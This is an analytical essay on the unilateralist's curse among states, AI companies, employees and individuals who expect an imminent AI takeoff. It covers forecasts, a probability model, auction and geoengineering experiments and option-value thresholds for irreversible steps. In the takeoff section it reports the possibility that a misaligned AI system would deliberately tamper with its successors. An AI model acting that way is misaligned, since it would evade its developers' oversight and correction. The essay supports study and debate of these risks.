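# The unilateralist's curse and drastic action by actors who expect an imminent AI takeoff

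## Takeoff beliefs and the drastic steps they might prompt

An AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. Nobody has seen one yet, but in the autumn of 2026 senior figures at the leading AI companies wrote that AI was starting to drive its own development. A reader who agrees with them may doubt that legislation, treaties and the ordinary build-up of evidence can keep pace, and may then see a drastic step as the responsible choice. A drastic step is an act that has large effects on others, is hard to undo and can be taken without their consent, such as a government's sabotage of a foreign data centre or an employee's leak of a powerful model. Many actors could take such steps on their own judgment alone, which exposes them to what philosophers call the unilateralist's curse, the tendency of well-meaning actors to take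 too many initiatives when each goes by its own estimate.

### Speed and date

People discussing takeoff often conflate timelines with takeoff speed. Timelines are forecasts of when AI will reach a given level, and takeoff speed is how fast it improves after that. A fast takeoff lasts days to months, and a slow one lasts years or more.

A person can expect AI to arrive soon but improve gradually. The essay *Lossy self-improvement* predicts momentous and destabilising changes within a few years, but a trend closer to a straight line than to an exponential curve, because friction reduces the gains from each round of improvement. Others might expect powerful AI to take longer but then speed up progress suddenly. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites a 2023 survey in which AI experts gave an even chance that AI would outperform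 people at nearly all tasks by 2047, a fairly distant date at the time. More than half also thought it at least as likely as not that technological progress would become more than ten times faster within five years of AI overtaking people at most tasks. The paper notes that expected arrival dates have quickly moved earlier since the survey.

The usual reason for expecting a fast takeoff is a feedback loop in AI research. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes how AI systems that become good at research would act as additional researchers and help build even better ones. Other technologies have had similar loops (better chips power better tools for designing chips), but people still did most of the work. As AI takes over more research tasks, each advance speeds up a larger share of the whole process. The loop can run quickly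 in software because a developer can put an improved model to work on research almost at once, while better hardware takes years to manufacture and build.

Chan and colleagues call the possible result an intelligence explosion, in which AI compresses years of advances into months or less. Writers also use the phrase "recursive self-improvement", but inconsistently. *When AI builds itself*, a report from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reserves the phrase for an AI system that can design and develop its own successor without human help, and adds that this point has not come and is not inevitable.

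A sudden takeoff would leave little time to correct mistakes, because someone has to notice a fault, trace its cause, choose a remedy and apply it. A developer can do all this before a stronger model arrives if the flawed one stays at the frontier for a year, but if automated research produces several generations in that time, the flaw may pass to the successors before anyone understands it. Chan and colleagues also raise the possibility that a misaligned system, one whose aims differ from what its developers intended, would deliberately tamper with its successors. They expect that as humans do less of the research, they will have fewer chances to spot problems and less expertise to fix them.

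Some defences cannot speed up along with the threats. AI might accelerate the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, whereas people must manufacture a vaccine, ship it and give it to one patient at a time. But Chan and colleagues acknowledge that AI could also accelerate safety research, and that it might surpass people in a few fields, such as mathematics, long before it does so in general, which would give society longer to respond.

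For someone considering a drastic step, an early takeoff therefore leaves less time to persuade others beforehand, and a fast one leaves no second chance afterwards. Someone who expects takeoff to be soon but gradual has reason to hurry, yet can hope that early failures will change minds. Someone who expects it to be late but sudden has years to argue and prepare. Waiting looks most dangerous to someone who expects takeoff to be both soon and sudden, because the time in which a step could still work would be short and might end without warning.

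### What informed people now expect

Anthropic's chief executive has publicly moved towards that belief. In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because it was getting better at building the next generation of AI. He thought this could outrun people's ability to understand and control the systems if left unchecked. He asked the industry to slow down, and argued that even an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability would greatly reduce the risk, provided that developers spent the time on alignment, the work of making AI systems act as people intend. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" but proposed that legislation set speed limits to prevent full recursive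 self-improvement.

Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, takes a similar view of the trend. In *An Alien Mind*, he reports a "strong expectation", based on internal results, that the current pace of progress could continue into recursive self-improvement. He thinks that the systems of the next few years are likely to bring jumps in capability at least as large as the recent ones, and that no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. He does not say how long it would take to get from human-level AI to something far beyond it, so the essay does not forecast a takeoff lasting weeks.

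Outsiders have reasons both to trust and to doubt these statements. Amodei and Pachocki see unreleased models and unpublished measurements, so they have a better view than almost anyone else. But outsiders cannot check the internal results, and both men work for companies that profit when customers and investors believe their products are powerful. Amodei mentions that critics have accused Anthropic of hype. However, both men are asking for constraints that would bind their own firms, which is hard to explain as advertising alone.

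Chan and colleagues give readers more to examine. The paper's authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the field, but also Pachocki and Anthropic's Jack Clark, so it is not an independent check on what the companies say. They report that some tentative extrapolations have AI automating research projects of several months by mid-2028, and they think that full automation of AI research within the next few years deserves serious attention. They then discuss what might prevent an explosion from following. Ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. The limited historical data suggest that a fully automated workforce would grow fast enough to overcome this, but the calculation rests on simplified models. Experiments also need computing power. If the useful ones must grow in step with the largest training runs, which nobody knows, then software alone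 could probably not set off an explosion. Data may run short in fields such as biology, where feedback from the real world is slow and costly, some tasks may resist automation, and long training runs may limit how quickly one generation can follow another. Chan and colleagues argue that a coherent path to an explosion exists and fits the evidence so far, but they do not predict that one will happen.

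The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates when particular AI milestones will arrive. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median for the "Automated Coder" more than a year earlier, to mid-2028, meaning he thinks it is as likely as not to have arrived by then. The group defines this milestone as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In a later update, the group reported that its timelines had become slightly shorter again. An automated coder is a stage on the way to takeoff, and forecasters who agree on when it will arrive can disagree about how fast AI will progress afterwards. One commenter on the Q1 update leaned towards an earlier date than one of the group's forecasters for automated coding but a later date for the next major milestone, which implies slower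 progress between the two.

The most direct attempt to measure the feedback loop gives some support to those who doubt that takeoff is imminent. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask when AI progress would accelerate by itself, with no growth in human labour, training compute or any other outside input. They start with algorithmic efficiency, which is higher the less computation a developer needs to reach a given level of ability. Today's efficiency affects future improvements in two ways. First, the stock of existing ideas can make new ones easier or harder to find, and in most industries economists have studied, it makes progress harder to sustain. Second, better algorithms produce a more capable AI, which then helps to find further improvements. The strength of this second effect is how strongly efficiency raises capability multiplied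 by how strongly capability raises the flow of improvements, so weakness in either weakens the whole loop. Acceleration sustains itself if, with both effects added together, a given percentage rise in efficiency brings a larger percentage rise in the flow of new improvements.

Cunningham and colleagues then make rough estimates, measuring AI capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. They estimate that acceleration becomes self-sustaining if one more point on the index makes AI research at least 15% more productive. Engineers' reports of how much AI helps them suggest a gain of about 9% since coding agents came into use. By this estimate, the feedback loop exists but is too weak to sustain itself.

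The result is useful but fragile. Cunningham and colleagues call it a back-of-the-envelope calculation, and it depends on reported gains in engineers' output. They see ample evidence that the return has been rising, and they do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. They also point out that, even past the threshold, a shortage of computing power, data or human judgment could end the spurt. Rapid progress in the laboratory also takes time to reach the rest of the world. Rendall and colleagues report the sceptics' reply that brilliant ideas must still pass through procurement and production before they change an economy.

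The doubters and the worried disagree less than it may appear. Chan and colleagues also say that the gains from automating AI research have not reached the threshold for an explosion, citing Cunningham and colleagues, and they add that newer systems are probably approaching it. The two sides disagree about how soon the loop might become strong enough, and about what would slow it down once it did. Honest people can reach very different answers from the current evidence.

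### Who could take which step

What an actor can do about a belief in imminent takeoff depends on its position. The belief may lead one actor to speed up AI development for much the same reason that another tries to halt it. Pachocki writes that the strongest argument he sees for continuing to train much smarter models quickly is the need for defences against the dangers of other AI. Rendall and colleagues describe how fear of being overtaken could drive states into a race.

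In a unilateral pause, a company stops its own frontier work without waiting for its rivals. Pachocki says that OpenAI will "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed". Only the handful of companies that build the most capable models can take this step. It is fairly reversible, since a company can restart, though it may never regain its former position. The number of companies able to take it may grow. Amodei already writes of a "sizable number" of actors that can build powerful AI.

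A company with a commanding lead might instead try a pivotal act, a term now used for a step by one AI project that prevents all others from building dangerous AI. Very few projects, if any, would have the means. Success would be close to permanent, because the act is meant to leave nobody able to reverse it.

Chan and colleagues warn that an intelligence explosion might let a state turn a modest military lead into a decisive one, and that this prospect could give its rivals a reason to strike or threaten first. An opinion piece in Common Dreams (2026) summarises an argument by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that any state openly seeking a monopoly on superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, would provoke sabotage by its rivals, including attacks on data centres. Rendall and colleagues think that even unjustified worries about a first strike might make states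 "quick on the trigger" in a crisis. They also observe that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, so governments are likely to judge the balance of power differently. Probably only a modest number of states could carry out serious sabotage. The victim could rebuild a data centre, but the attack might also start a war, which would be irreversible.

Some employees have resigned in protest. Singh (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development*, reports that the researchers Jacob Coxon and Joe Benton left Anthropic around the time of Amodei's first essay, and that Coxon warned as he left that companies were racing towards self-improving superintelligence. Resignation is a mild step, because the employer can hire someone else. Employees could also publish a company's secrets, smuggle out a copy of a model or damage a training run. The company can repeat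 a damaged run, but it cannot recall a model once strangers have copied it. Chan and colleagues put the number of researchers at frontier companies in the thousands.

A private person outside the AI industry could use cruder means, such as threats, damage to buildings, or violence against people who work on AI. Almost anyone could attempt these acts, so the number of potential actors is many times larger than any company's staff, and any deaths would be irreversible.

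None of these actors needs anyone else's agreement to act, and the evidence on takeoff is inconclusive enough that some will sincerely believe little time is left while others, just as sincerely, believe they have years. If each decides alone, will they take drastic steps too often, too rarely or about as often as they should?

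## How separate judgments lead to too much action

Well-meaning actors who each decide alone will take harmful steps too often, even if each of them usually judges well. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, explain why with a simple model. In one of their examples, twenty countries can each cool the planet by spraying particles into the atmosphere. Nineteen think the harm would outweigh the benefit, but the twentieth disagrees and goes ahead. The temperature drops for everyone, and the judgment of the other nineteen has no effect on the outcome.

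Bostrom and colleagues call this a unilateralist situation, where each member of a group can undertake or spoil an initiative whatever the others think. The same logic applies to spoiling with the signs reversed, so the model below covers only undertaking.

### The model

Any one of N actors can take the step. The step has a true value V, which counts its effects on everybody and stays the same whoever takes it. V is positive if the step would do more good than harm and negative if it would do more harm. Nobody knows V, so each actor estimates it. Each estimate equals V plus a random error. The errors are independent, so knowing one actor's error doesn't help predict another's. An actor takes the step if its own estimate is above zero and otherwise does nothing.

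Suppose the step is harmful. An actor goes wrong only if its error is large enough to lift a negative value above zero. Call the chance of such an error p. The actor then holds back with a chance of 1 − p. Because the errors are independent, the chance that all N actors hold back is 1 − p multiplied by itself N times, or (1 − p)^N. In every other case at least one of them goes ahead, so the chance that the step happens is

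1 − (1 − p)^N

Bostrom and colleagues calculate the chance that someone acts when errors follow a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of 1, roughly the size of a typical error. They set V at −1, so the harm is about as large as a typical error, and a single actor misjudges the step 16% of the time. They report that the chance of someone acting passes 50% with four actors, though the exact figure is 49.9%. The table gives the chance for other numbers of actors and for more harmful steps (V = −2 and V = −3), which are illustrations calculated from the same formula.

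| Actors able to take the step | V = −1 | V = −2 | V = −3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 2% | 0.1% |
| 4 | 50% | 9% | 0.5% |
| 5 | 58% | 11% | 0.7% |
| 10 | 82% | 21% | 1.3% |
| 20 | 97% | 37% | 2.7% |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | almost 100% | 74% |

With a handful of actors, the danger comes mainly from mildly harmful steps, because few people mistake a disastrous step for a good one. With a thousand actors, roughly the number of research staff at the frontier AI companies, someone will probably take even a step that only one person in 740 would mistake for a good one.

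The bottom row is somewhat doubtful, however, because it depends on how often people make enormous mistakes, and nobody knows whether real errors about AI still follow a bell curve at that size. In *The Unilateralist's Curse*, an earlier working-paper version, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) prove that the chance that someone acts approaches certainty as actors are added, unless errors have a maximum size and the harm exceeds it. In that case, nobody ever makes a large enough mistake to act, and adding actors makes no difference.

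Uncertainty in the actors' estimates matters as much as the number of actors. If the typical error were twice as large and the harm stayed at −1, p would rise from 16% to 31%, and the chance that at least one of five actors goes ahead would rise from 58% to 84%. These figures are illustrative, but they bear on takeoff because informed people looking at the same evidence disagree by years about when it will happen and even more about how fast it will be. An actor estimating what a drastic step would achieve faces all that uncertainty, as well as uncertainty about whether the step would work.

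Having many independent deciders causes problems almost only when the step is harmful. If V is +1, the group misses out only if every actor underestimates the step badly enough to hold back. With five actors, the chance of that is about one in ten thousand. Bostrom and colleagues therefore see little problem with positive initiatives.

Suppose there are ten possible steps, five worth +1 and five worth −1, and that all actors are equally competent and well-meaning. A single actor deciding alone would take about four of the good steps and one of the bad ones, for a net gain of 3.4. If any one of five actors could take each step, all five good steps would happen, but so would about three of the bad ones, and the gain would fall to 2.1. With twenty actors, nearly all ten steps would happen, and the gain would almost disappear.

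### Why good intentions do not prevent it

All the actors in the model want what is best for everyone and disagree only about what that is. Their estimates are also unbiased, since each actor is as likely to underestimate the step's value as to overestimate it. The group still acts too often because actors with low estimates do nothing, which cannot stop someone else from acting, so the highest estimate determines whether the step is taken.

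Bias can make the problem worse, but Bostrom and colleagues treat it as a separate problem. An optimistic actor might take a very harmful step even if nobody else were able to take it. If all the actors lean towards pessimism, the chance of a mistaken step still grows with their number, as long as large errors remain possible. In some intermediate cases, the curse would help by offsetting the actors' excessive caution.

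Economists call the same pattern in auctions the winner's curse. In the 1950s and 1960s, American oil companies bid for drilling rights without knowing how much oil they would find. Thaler and Imas (2025), in *Economics anomalies are interesting to read about, but do they matter?*, recount how engineers at the oil company Atlantic Richfield noticed that the sites it won usually disappointed. The company won where its geologists had been particularly optimistic, which was where they were most likely to have been wrong. The problem gets worse with more rivals. Thaler (1988) quotes the engineers Capen, Clapp and Campbell, who wrote that a bidder who beats two or three others may feel fine, but one who beats 50 should feel ill.

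When a unilateralist acting for the common good makes a mistake, everyone shares the harm, whereas an auction winner that overpays loses its own money. This may make the unilateralist's mistake harder to correct, because an oil company that keeps overpaying will see the losses in its accounts, but a person who takes one drastic step for the good of humanity may never find out clearly whether it was right.

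The Marquis de Condorcet's jury theorem, published in 1785, shows that a majority vote becomes more reliable as a group grows if each member is more likely to be right than wrong and their errors are independent. The actors in the model meet both conditions. With V at −1, each of them is right 84% of the time, so a majority of five would wrongly favour the step only about 3% of the time, and a majority of eleven about 0.4% of the time. But if any member can act alone, the chance that the step happens is 58% with five members and 85% with eleven.

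Bostrom and colleagues explain the difference by comparing the average estimate with the highest one. As the group grows, the average gets closer to the truth, while the highest estimate rises further above it. On the assumptions above, the most optimistic of five actors overestimates the step's value by about 1.2 on average, and the most optimistic of twenty by about 1.9. The average of all twenty estimates would typically miss by only about 0.2. A large group's average estimate is therefore a very good guide to whether to act, but in a unilateralist situation no one has to follow it.

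### Rabbits and the atomic bomb

One of several historical cases that Bostrom and colleagues offer is the introduction of rabbits to Australia. In the mid-nineteenth century the country had almost no wild rabbits, though many people could have introduced them. In 1859 Thomas Austin, a wealthy grazier, had a dozen or two brought from England. He reportedly thought that they "could do little harm" and would provide some hunting. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland. As in the model, a single optimist was enough, and nobody could undo what he had done. The fit is imperfect because Austin seems to have been thinking partly of his own sport.

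Joseph Rotblat's case is closer to that of someone who expects an AI takeoff. In 1939 Rotblat, a Polish physicist, noticed that splitting uranium released more neutrons than it required, and realised that a chain reaction could cause an explosion of unprecedented power. He assumed, correctly, that scientists elsewhere were doing similar experiments. At first he vowed to tell nobody, and Bostrom and colleagues think it plausible that others kept quiet for similar reasons. When war broke out he changed his mind, because the Germans were probably working on a bomb. He confided in colleagues, and Bostrom and colleagues credit him with triggering Britain's atomic bomb project by doing so.

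Rotblat later left the Manhattan Project, having come to think that he had overestimated the German threat and underestimated the likelihood that the United States would use the bomb offensively. Both errors had made acting look better than it was. Under the model, the person who acts first is likely to have made errors of this kind, although Bostrom and colleagues say it may be too soon to judge whether his decision was a mistake.

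Neither case can show how common the curse is. People remember the rabbits because they were a disaster, and nobody kept a record of the landowners who considered importing some and decided against it. To measure how often people act when they shouldn't, researchers need a setting in which they know the right choice.

### What happens in the laboratory

Bazerman and Samuelson (1983) studied the winner's curse in *I Won the Auction But Don't Want the Prize*. They had 419 business students at Boston University bid for collections of coins and paper clips, each worth $8.00, without telling them the value. The students wrote down an estimate and a sealed bid, knowing how many rivals they faced. They undervalued the collections on average, with a mean estimate of $5.13. Even so, the average winning bid was $10.01, so the average winner stood to lose about two dollars.

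The students bid cautiously, at about 41% of their own estimates on average, but they made almost no further allowance for the number of rivals, which ranged from 3 to 25. Ordinary caution was therefore not enough to protect the highest bidder. The result has limits. The losses were uneven, with the average winning bid below $8.00 in 22 of the 48 auctions and large overbids in the rest raising the mean. The students also had no feedback between auctions, so they could not learn from losses. But inexperience cannot be the whole explanation, because Thaler and Imas report similar disappointments among oil companies, publishers and professional sports teams, all with expert advice and a great deal of money at stake.

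Researchers have used auctions to test whether the most optimistic person in a group is usually too optimistic. They have also tested what happens when the person who wants the most of something decides for everyone, which is called "free driving". The term comes from the debate on solar geoengineering, which means cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight away from it. Because this is cheap, the country that wants the most cooling could impose it on all the others.

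In *Solar geoengineering may lead to excessive cooling and high strategic uncertainty* (2020), Abatayo, Bosetti and colleagues tested the idea with students at the University of Bologna, in six sessions of 24. The students played in teams of two, and the experimenters never mentioned climate. In the main part of the experiment, six teams formed a group and each decided how many units to produce. The ideal group total was 2 units for two of the teams, 6 for another two and 10 for the last two. A team lost 4 points for each unit it produced and 10 points for each unit by which the group's total differed from the team's ideal.

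The best total for the group was 6, since going higher would help two teams and hurt four. But the two teams that wanted 10 had good reason to continue, because a team that produced another unit gave up 4 points and avoided losing 10. The average total was 9.8, and the teams with the highest ideal total produced 86% of the units. Together the six teams earned 82% of what they could have earned at a total of 6.

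In another version, teams could also cancel one another's production. The average total fell to almost exactly 6, yet earnings dropped to 34% of the maximum. Teams spent points undoing each other's work, and the total swung widely from round to round. Bostrom and colleagues had warned that actors who disagree about a reversible initiative could end up in this kind of wasteful tug-of-war. The power to undo a step is therefore a poor safeguard unless the actors coordinate its use.

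Cherry, Kroll and colleagues (2024), in *Solar Geoengineering, Free‑Driving and Conflict*, repeated the experiment in Wyoming with 192 students, who played as individuals in groups of three that changed every round. In the basic version, the total averaged 10.01, while the best total was again 6. The player who wanted the most supplied 64% of the total, a smaller share than in Bologna, because the others produced more than theory predicts. Cherry and colleagues also tested a version closer to a unilateralist situation, in which the highest single contribution, rather than the sum, set the level for everyone. The level was still far too high, at 9.48.

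These experiments support only part of the argument. The players knew all the payoffs, and each total had a certain result, so nobody misjudged the payoffs. They wanted different things and were paid for pursuing their own interests. The bidders in the auctions did make mistaken estimates, but they were also pursuing their own interests. Neither kind of experiment gave the chance to act alone to people who shared a goal and disagreed only about how to reach it. The case for the curse among altruists rests on the mathematics, and the auctions and the geoengineering games each support one part of the mechanism.

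Disputes about AI can also come from different wants rather than different judgments. Two people might agree on every forecast and still disagree about a drastic step, because one gives more weight to a small risk of extinction and the other to the diseases that advanced AI might cure. Sharing evidence would not resolve their disagreement, and the person keener on the step would behave like a free driver.

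### How well the model fits drastic steps on AI

The model assumes that one actor is enough to bring about the outcome. This is true of an employee who publishes a powerful AI model and of an attacker who kills someone. It is less true of a company that pauses its own work to slow the whole field, because it needs others to follow. The decision to go ahead fits the model better. If training or releasing a much more capable system would endanger everyone, one developer that considers it safe can create the danger, however many others hold back.

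Even where one actor is enough, most people who believe that sabotage would help will never attempt it, and some who try will fail. Suppose that only one in ten of those who misjudge a step carries it through. With twenty actors and V at −1, the chance that the step happens falls from 97% to 27%. With a thousand actors, it remains almost certain. Practical obstacles therefore seem to protect well only against steps that few actors can take. The figures are again illustrative, and they leave out the harm that a failed attempt can do.

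The number of actors can also grow. Bostrom and colleagues write that for much of the Cold War, probably only four governments knew how a hydrogen bomb worked, and none of them chose to reveal it. In 1979 the staff of the *Progressive*, an American magazine, pieced together the mechanism and published it because they thought nuclear secrecy did more harm than good. People who strongly favour a step may work to become capable of it, while those who think it a bad idea never acquire the means. Those able to take a drastic step may therefore favour it more than informed people in general do, which would make the problem worse than it is in the model.

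Another assumption is that the step has the same value whoever takes it. This is nearly true of a leak, since a copied model is equally available whoever released it, but it is false of most other steps. A pause by the leading developer would have different effects from a pause by a company two years behind. A pivotal act might be far worse if a reckless project carried it out than if a careful one did. A developer could therefore be right that its own action would be good, even if the same action by any rival would be bad.

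The curse still applies after this change, but in a weaker form. Each actor now estimates the value of its own version of the step and may misjudge a harmful one. If five actors have chances of 5%, 10%, 15%, 20% and 30% of doing so, the chance that at least one makes this mistake is 59%, about the same as before. But an actor can learn less from the others' restraint. A rival may have held back because it doubted the step, or only because it doubted its own ability to carry it out well. The actor also has to judge whether it is unusually trustworthy, and few people are impartial about their own trustworthiness.

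The model's assumption that actors are altruistic is also an idealisation. AI companies have investors, states want power, and a violent individual may want attention. Bostrom and colleagues note that a self-interested actor can do harm because it overestimates its own gain, or because it correctly judges that it will gain at everyone else's expense.

Private interests can also discourage a drastic step. A company that pauses may lose customers, and an employee who leaks may go to prison. An actor who faces such losses will proceed only if the step looks clearly good. If the losses equal one unit on the model's scale, actors will take a step with a value of −1 only as often as they would otherwise take a step with a value of −2, and the chance that at least one of five actors goes ahead falls from 58% to 11%. The curse is therefore a stronger argument against steps that are anonymous or require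 little sacrifice than against those that require a large one. For a company considering a pause, the private losses might even outweigh the curse and lead to too little action.

The assumption that actors' errors are independent is probably the least realistic one. People who worry about takeoff read the same forecasts and often know one another. Shared errors make it less likely that one actor judges very differently from the rest, but they also make it possible for everyone to make the same mistake.

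### The curse and the race

A race also leads to too much dangerous activity, but it does so because each actor gains something for itself by moving first, or loses by moving second. Two AI developers might both judge V correctly, agree that faster progress is bad for the world, and still speed up because each would rather lead than follow. Under the curse, by contrast, the actor that goes ahead gains nothing for itself and believes that it is helping.

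One way to tell the curse from a race is to ask what would make the actor stop. The problem was the curse if an accurate estimate of the step's effects on everyone would be enough, and a race if the actor would continue until it had a guarantee that its rivals would stop too. Many real cases contain both. Bostrom and colleagues mention journalists who hold sensitive information, any one of whom can publish it in the belief that the public interest outweighs the harm. But a news outlet also profits from being first, so even editors who agreed about the harm might hurry to print.

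The same mixture affects AI. Amodei's call for the whole industry to slow down addresses the race, because no company would have to slow down alone. It would do little to stop an employee who honestly believes that releasing a model will save lives, or a government that honestly believes an attack on a data centre will prevent a catastrophe.

Fear that a rival will get there first can also affect an honest estimate of V. According to Bostrom and colleagues, Rotblat acted for the public interest and thought it right to share his discovery only because Germany might get the bomb first. An AI developer that pushes ahead because a less careful rival is close behind may be equally sincere, but its estimate will be only as accurate as its information about the rival.

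## How a believed deadline lowers the bar for acting

In the model of the curse, an actor acts whenever it expects more good than harm, however small the difference. Before an irreversible act, an actor would normally require a larger expected benefit, because waiting keeps the choice open until more is known. This higher bar weakens the curse by making mistaken action less likely. An actor who thinks time is running out has less reason to require that larger benefit.

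### What waiting is worth

Economists first worked out the value of keeping a choice open while studying decisions about wild land. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher published the idea in 1974, and Claude Henry published a similar one the same year. In *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, Fisher (1997) restates it as a choice between developing and preserving land in each of two periods. Development is permanent, and the owner won't learn what the land will be worth in the second period until that period begins.

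Suppose developed land will be worth 6 in the second period, while preserved land will be worth either 10 or nothing, with equal chances. Preserved land is then worth 5 on average, so an owner who looks only at averages will develop now. An owner who waits can preserve the land if it turns out to be worth 10 and develop it otherwise. Waiting therefore yields an average of 8, which is 2 more than developed land is worth. The owner should develop now only if doing so would earn more than 2 in the first period.

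Written generally, with X and Y for the later worth of developed and preserved land and E for an average over the possibilities, the gain from learning is

E[max(X, Y)] − max(E[X], E[Y])

The value of the option to postpone is never negative, because an owner who learns something useless can ignore it. This value also doesn't depend on any dislike of risk. But Fisher points out that the option has value only because the owner learns by waiting, and the information has value only because the owner is still free to use it. He admits that generations of cost-benefit analysts, himself included, left this value out by replacing uncertain future benefits with their average. The finding that uncertainty favours restraint is most secure for all-or-nothing choices, and does not always hold when an actor can choose how large a step to take.

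Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck analysed the same problem for businesses in their 1994 book *Investment under Uncertainty*. A firm can build a factory now, at a cost it cannot recover, or wait to see whether the price of its product rises or falls. Fisher considers the two theories formally equivalent, but Traeger's *On option values in environmental and resource economics* (2014) distinguishes what they measure. The environmental economists measured the value of learning to someone who preserves the land, whereas Dixit and Pindyck measured the net value of waiting. If developing at once would earn 1 in the first period, the learning in the example is still worth 2, but the net value of waiting is only 1. An actor considering a drastic step needs the net figure, because it may lose the chance to act if it waits.

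McDonald and Siegel (1982), in *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, calculated how far the benefits of an irreversible project should exceed its costs before starting it is worthwhile. In one of their examples, a government can delay building a canal through Everglades National Park but cannot repair the park afterwards, so it needs such a margin. If the project's value has no trend but typically changes by about 14% a year, and the interest rate is 2%, the government should wait until the benefits are twice the costs.

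McDonald and Siegel also studied opportunities that can vanish without notice, as when a rival releases a better version of a product that an inventor has yet to launch. This risk affects the decision in the same way as a higher interest rate, so it reduces the required margin. Their formula implies that the benefits in the example need to be only 1.33 times the costs if the opportunity will last ten years on average, and only 1.10 times if it will last one.

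### The threshold

The same reasoning applies in a simpler case, where an actor is considering a drastic step that is either good, with a gain of G, or bad, with a loss of L. The actor has confidence c that the step is good. If the actor waits, it will learn which it is, but the window in which the step can work may have closed by then. The chance that the window is still open is s.

Acting now has an expected value of cG − (1 − c)L. Waiting has an expected value of scG, because the actor will go ahead only if the step proves good and the window is open, and will otherwise do nothing. Acting now is better when

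(1 − s)cG > (1 − c)L

The left side is the expected cost of waiting, which comes from good steps that the actor discovers too late. The right side is the expected cost of acting, which comes from bad steps that it would have avoided by waiting. Solving for c gives the action threshold:

c > L / (L + (1 − s)G)

When the gain and the loss are equal, an actor that gives the window a 90% chance of staying open needs 91% confidence to act. The threshold falls to 67% if that chance is 50%, and to 53% if it is 10%. An actor with unlimited time should wait until it is certain, while one that is sure the window will close needs only better than even odds, which matches the test in the model of the curse.

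A forecast of takeoff implies a value for s, the chance that the window is still open when the actor learns whether the step is good. Suppose learning this takes six months, and the window, while open, is equally likely to close in any given month. If the window lasts T years on average, the chance that it is still open after t years is e^(−t/T). An actor who expects it to last one year on average puts s at 61% and needs 72% confidence that the step is good before acting. One who expects ten years puts s at 95% and needs 95% confidence.

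If both actors are 75% confident that the step is good, the one who expects takeoff in one year acts and the one who expects it in ten years waits. With the gain and the loss each set at 1, acting now has an expected value of 0.50 for both. Waiting has an expected value of 0.45 for the first actor and 0.71 for the second. An argument between them could sound like a dispute about ethics, even though they agree about the step, the harm it might do and the evidence for it, and disagree only about when takeoff will come.

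The time needed to learn matters as much as the length of the window. If one month of inquiry would settle the question, even the actor who expects a year should be at least 93% confident before acting. Someone in a hurry has good reason to look for quick evidence first. But the actor may learn less by waiting than the simple case assumes. If six months had only a 50% chance of settling the question, and the actor otherwise learned nothing, the two thresholds would fall from 72% to 64% and from 95% to 91%.

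Someone who expects takeoff to be sudden as well as soon may doubt that clear evidence will arrive while there is still time to act. They would then see little value in waiting, even if they aren't unusually confident that acting is good.

### Steps that can be undone

A low threshold can be reasonable when the actor can undo most of a step's harm, because L is then small and waiting for near certainty would waste good opportunities. McDonald and Siegel note that if an investor could always recover the cost of an investment, waiting would have no value. The table gives illustrative figures, calculated from the formula, for the confidence an actor needs if learning takes six months.

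| Average window the actor expects | Loss one tenth of the gain | Loss equal to the gain | Loss ten times the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 10% | 54% | 92% |
| 1 year | 20% | 72% | 96% |
| 10 years | 67% | 95% | 99.5% |

The forecast greatly lowers the threshold for acting when the possible loss is small, but has very little effect when the loss is large. A short window can remove the reason to wait, but the threshold never falls below L / (L + G), where L is the possible loss and G is the possible gain. For a step that could do ten times as much harm as good, that minimum is 91%.

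Actors may underestimate L because they treat a step as fully reversible when only part of it is. The essay *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* treats reversibility as a matter of degree that depends on how far the effects would fade if left alone and how far the actor could reverse them by trying. If a company pauses, L includes any customers and any lead it never wins back.

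### What a deadline does to a group

The model of the curse can include the chance to wait. Suppose, as before, that a typical error is 1 and that the step is harmful, with a true value of −1. Each actor treats its own estimate as the centre of a bell-shaped range of possible values and knows that it will learn the true value in six months. It calculates the expected value of waiting by averaging over this range, counting negative values as zero because it would not act on them, and multiplying the result by s. It acts now only if its estimate is higher than the expected value of waiting.

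This sets the lowest estimate at which each actor will act. That minimum is zero if the actor is sure the window will have closed, 0.37 if it expects the window to last a year on average, and 1.17 if it expects ten years. The next table, also an illustration, shows the chance that at least one actor takes the harmful step before learning the truth.

| What all the actors expect | Estimate needed to act | Five actors | Twenty actors |
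|---|---|---|---|
| The window will close before they learn | 0 | 58% | 97% |
| It will last 1 year on average | 0.37 | 36% | 83% |
| It will last 10 years on average | 1.17 | 7% | 26% |

The step is equally harmful in every row, and the actors judge it equally accurately. Patient actors make the same errors, but most discover them before acting. With five actors, replacing a ten-year forecast with a one-year one makes the harmful step about five times as likely.

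Actors will often have different forecasts, and the one who expects takeoff soonest is likely to act first. The others may intend to wait for better evidence, but that won't stop an actor who sees no point in waiting. If each actor independently has a 5% chance of holding an extreme forecast, the chance that at least one does is 92% among fifty actors and 23% among five.

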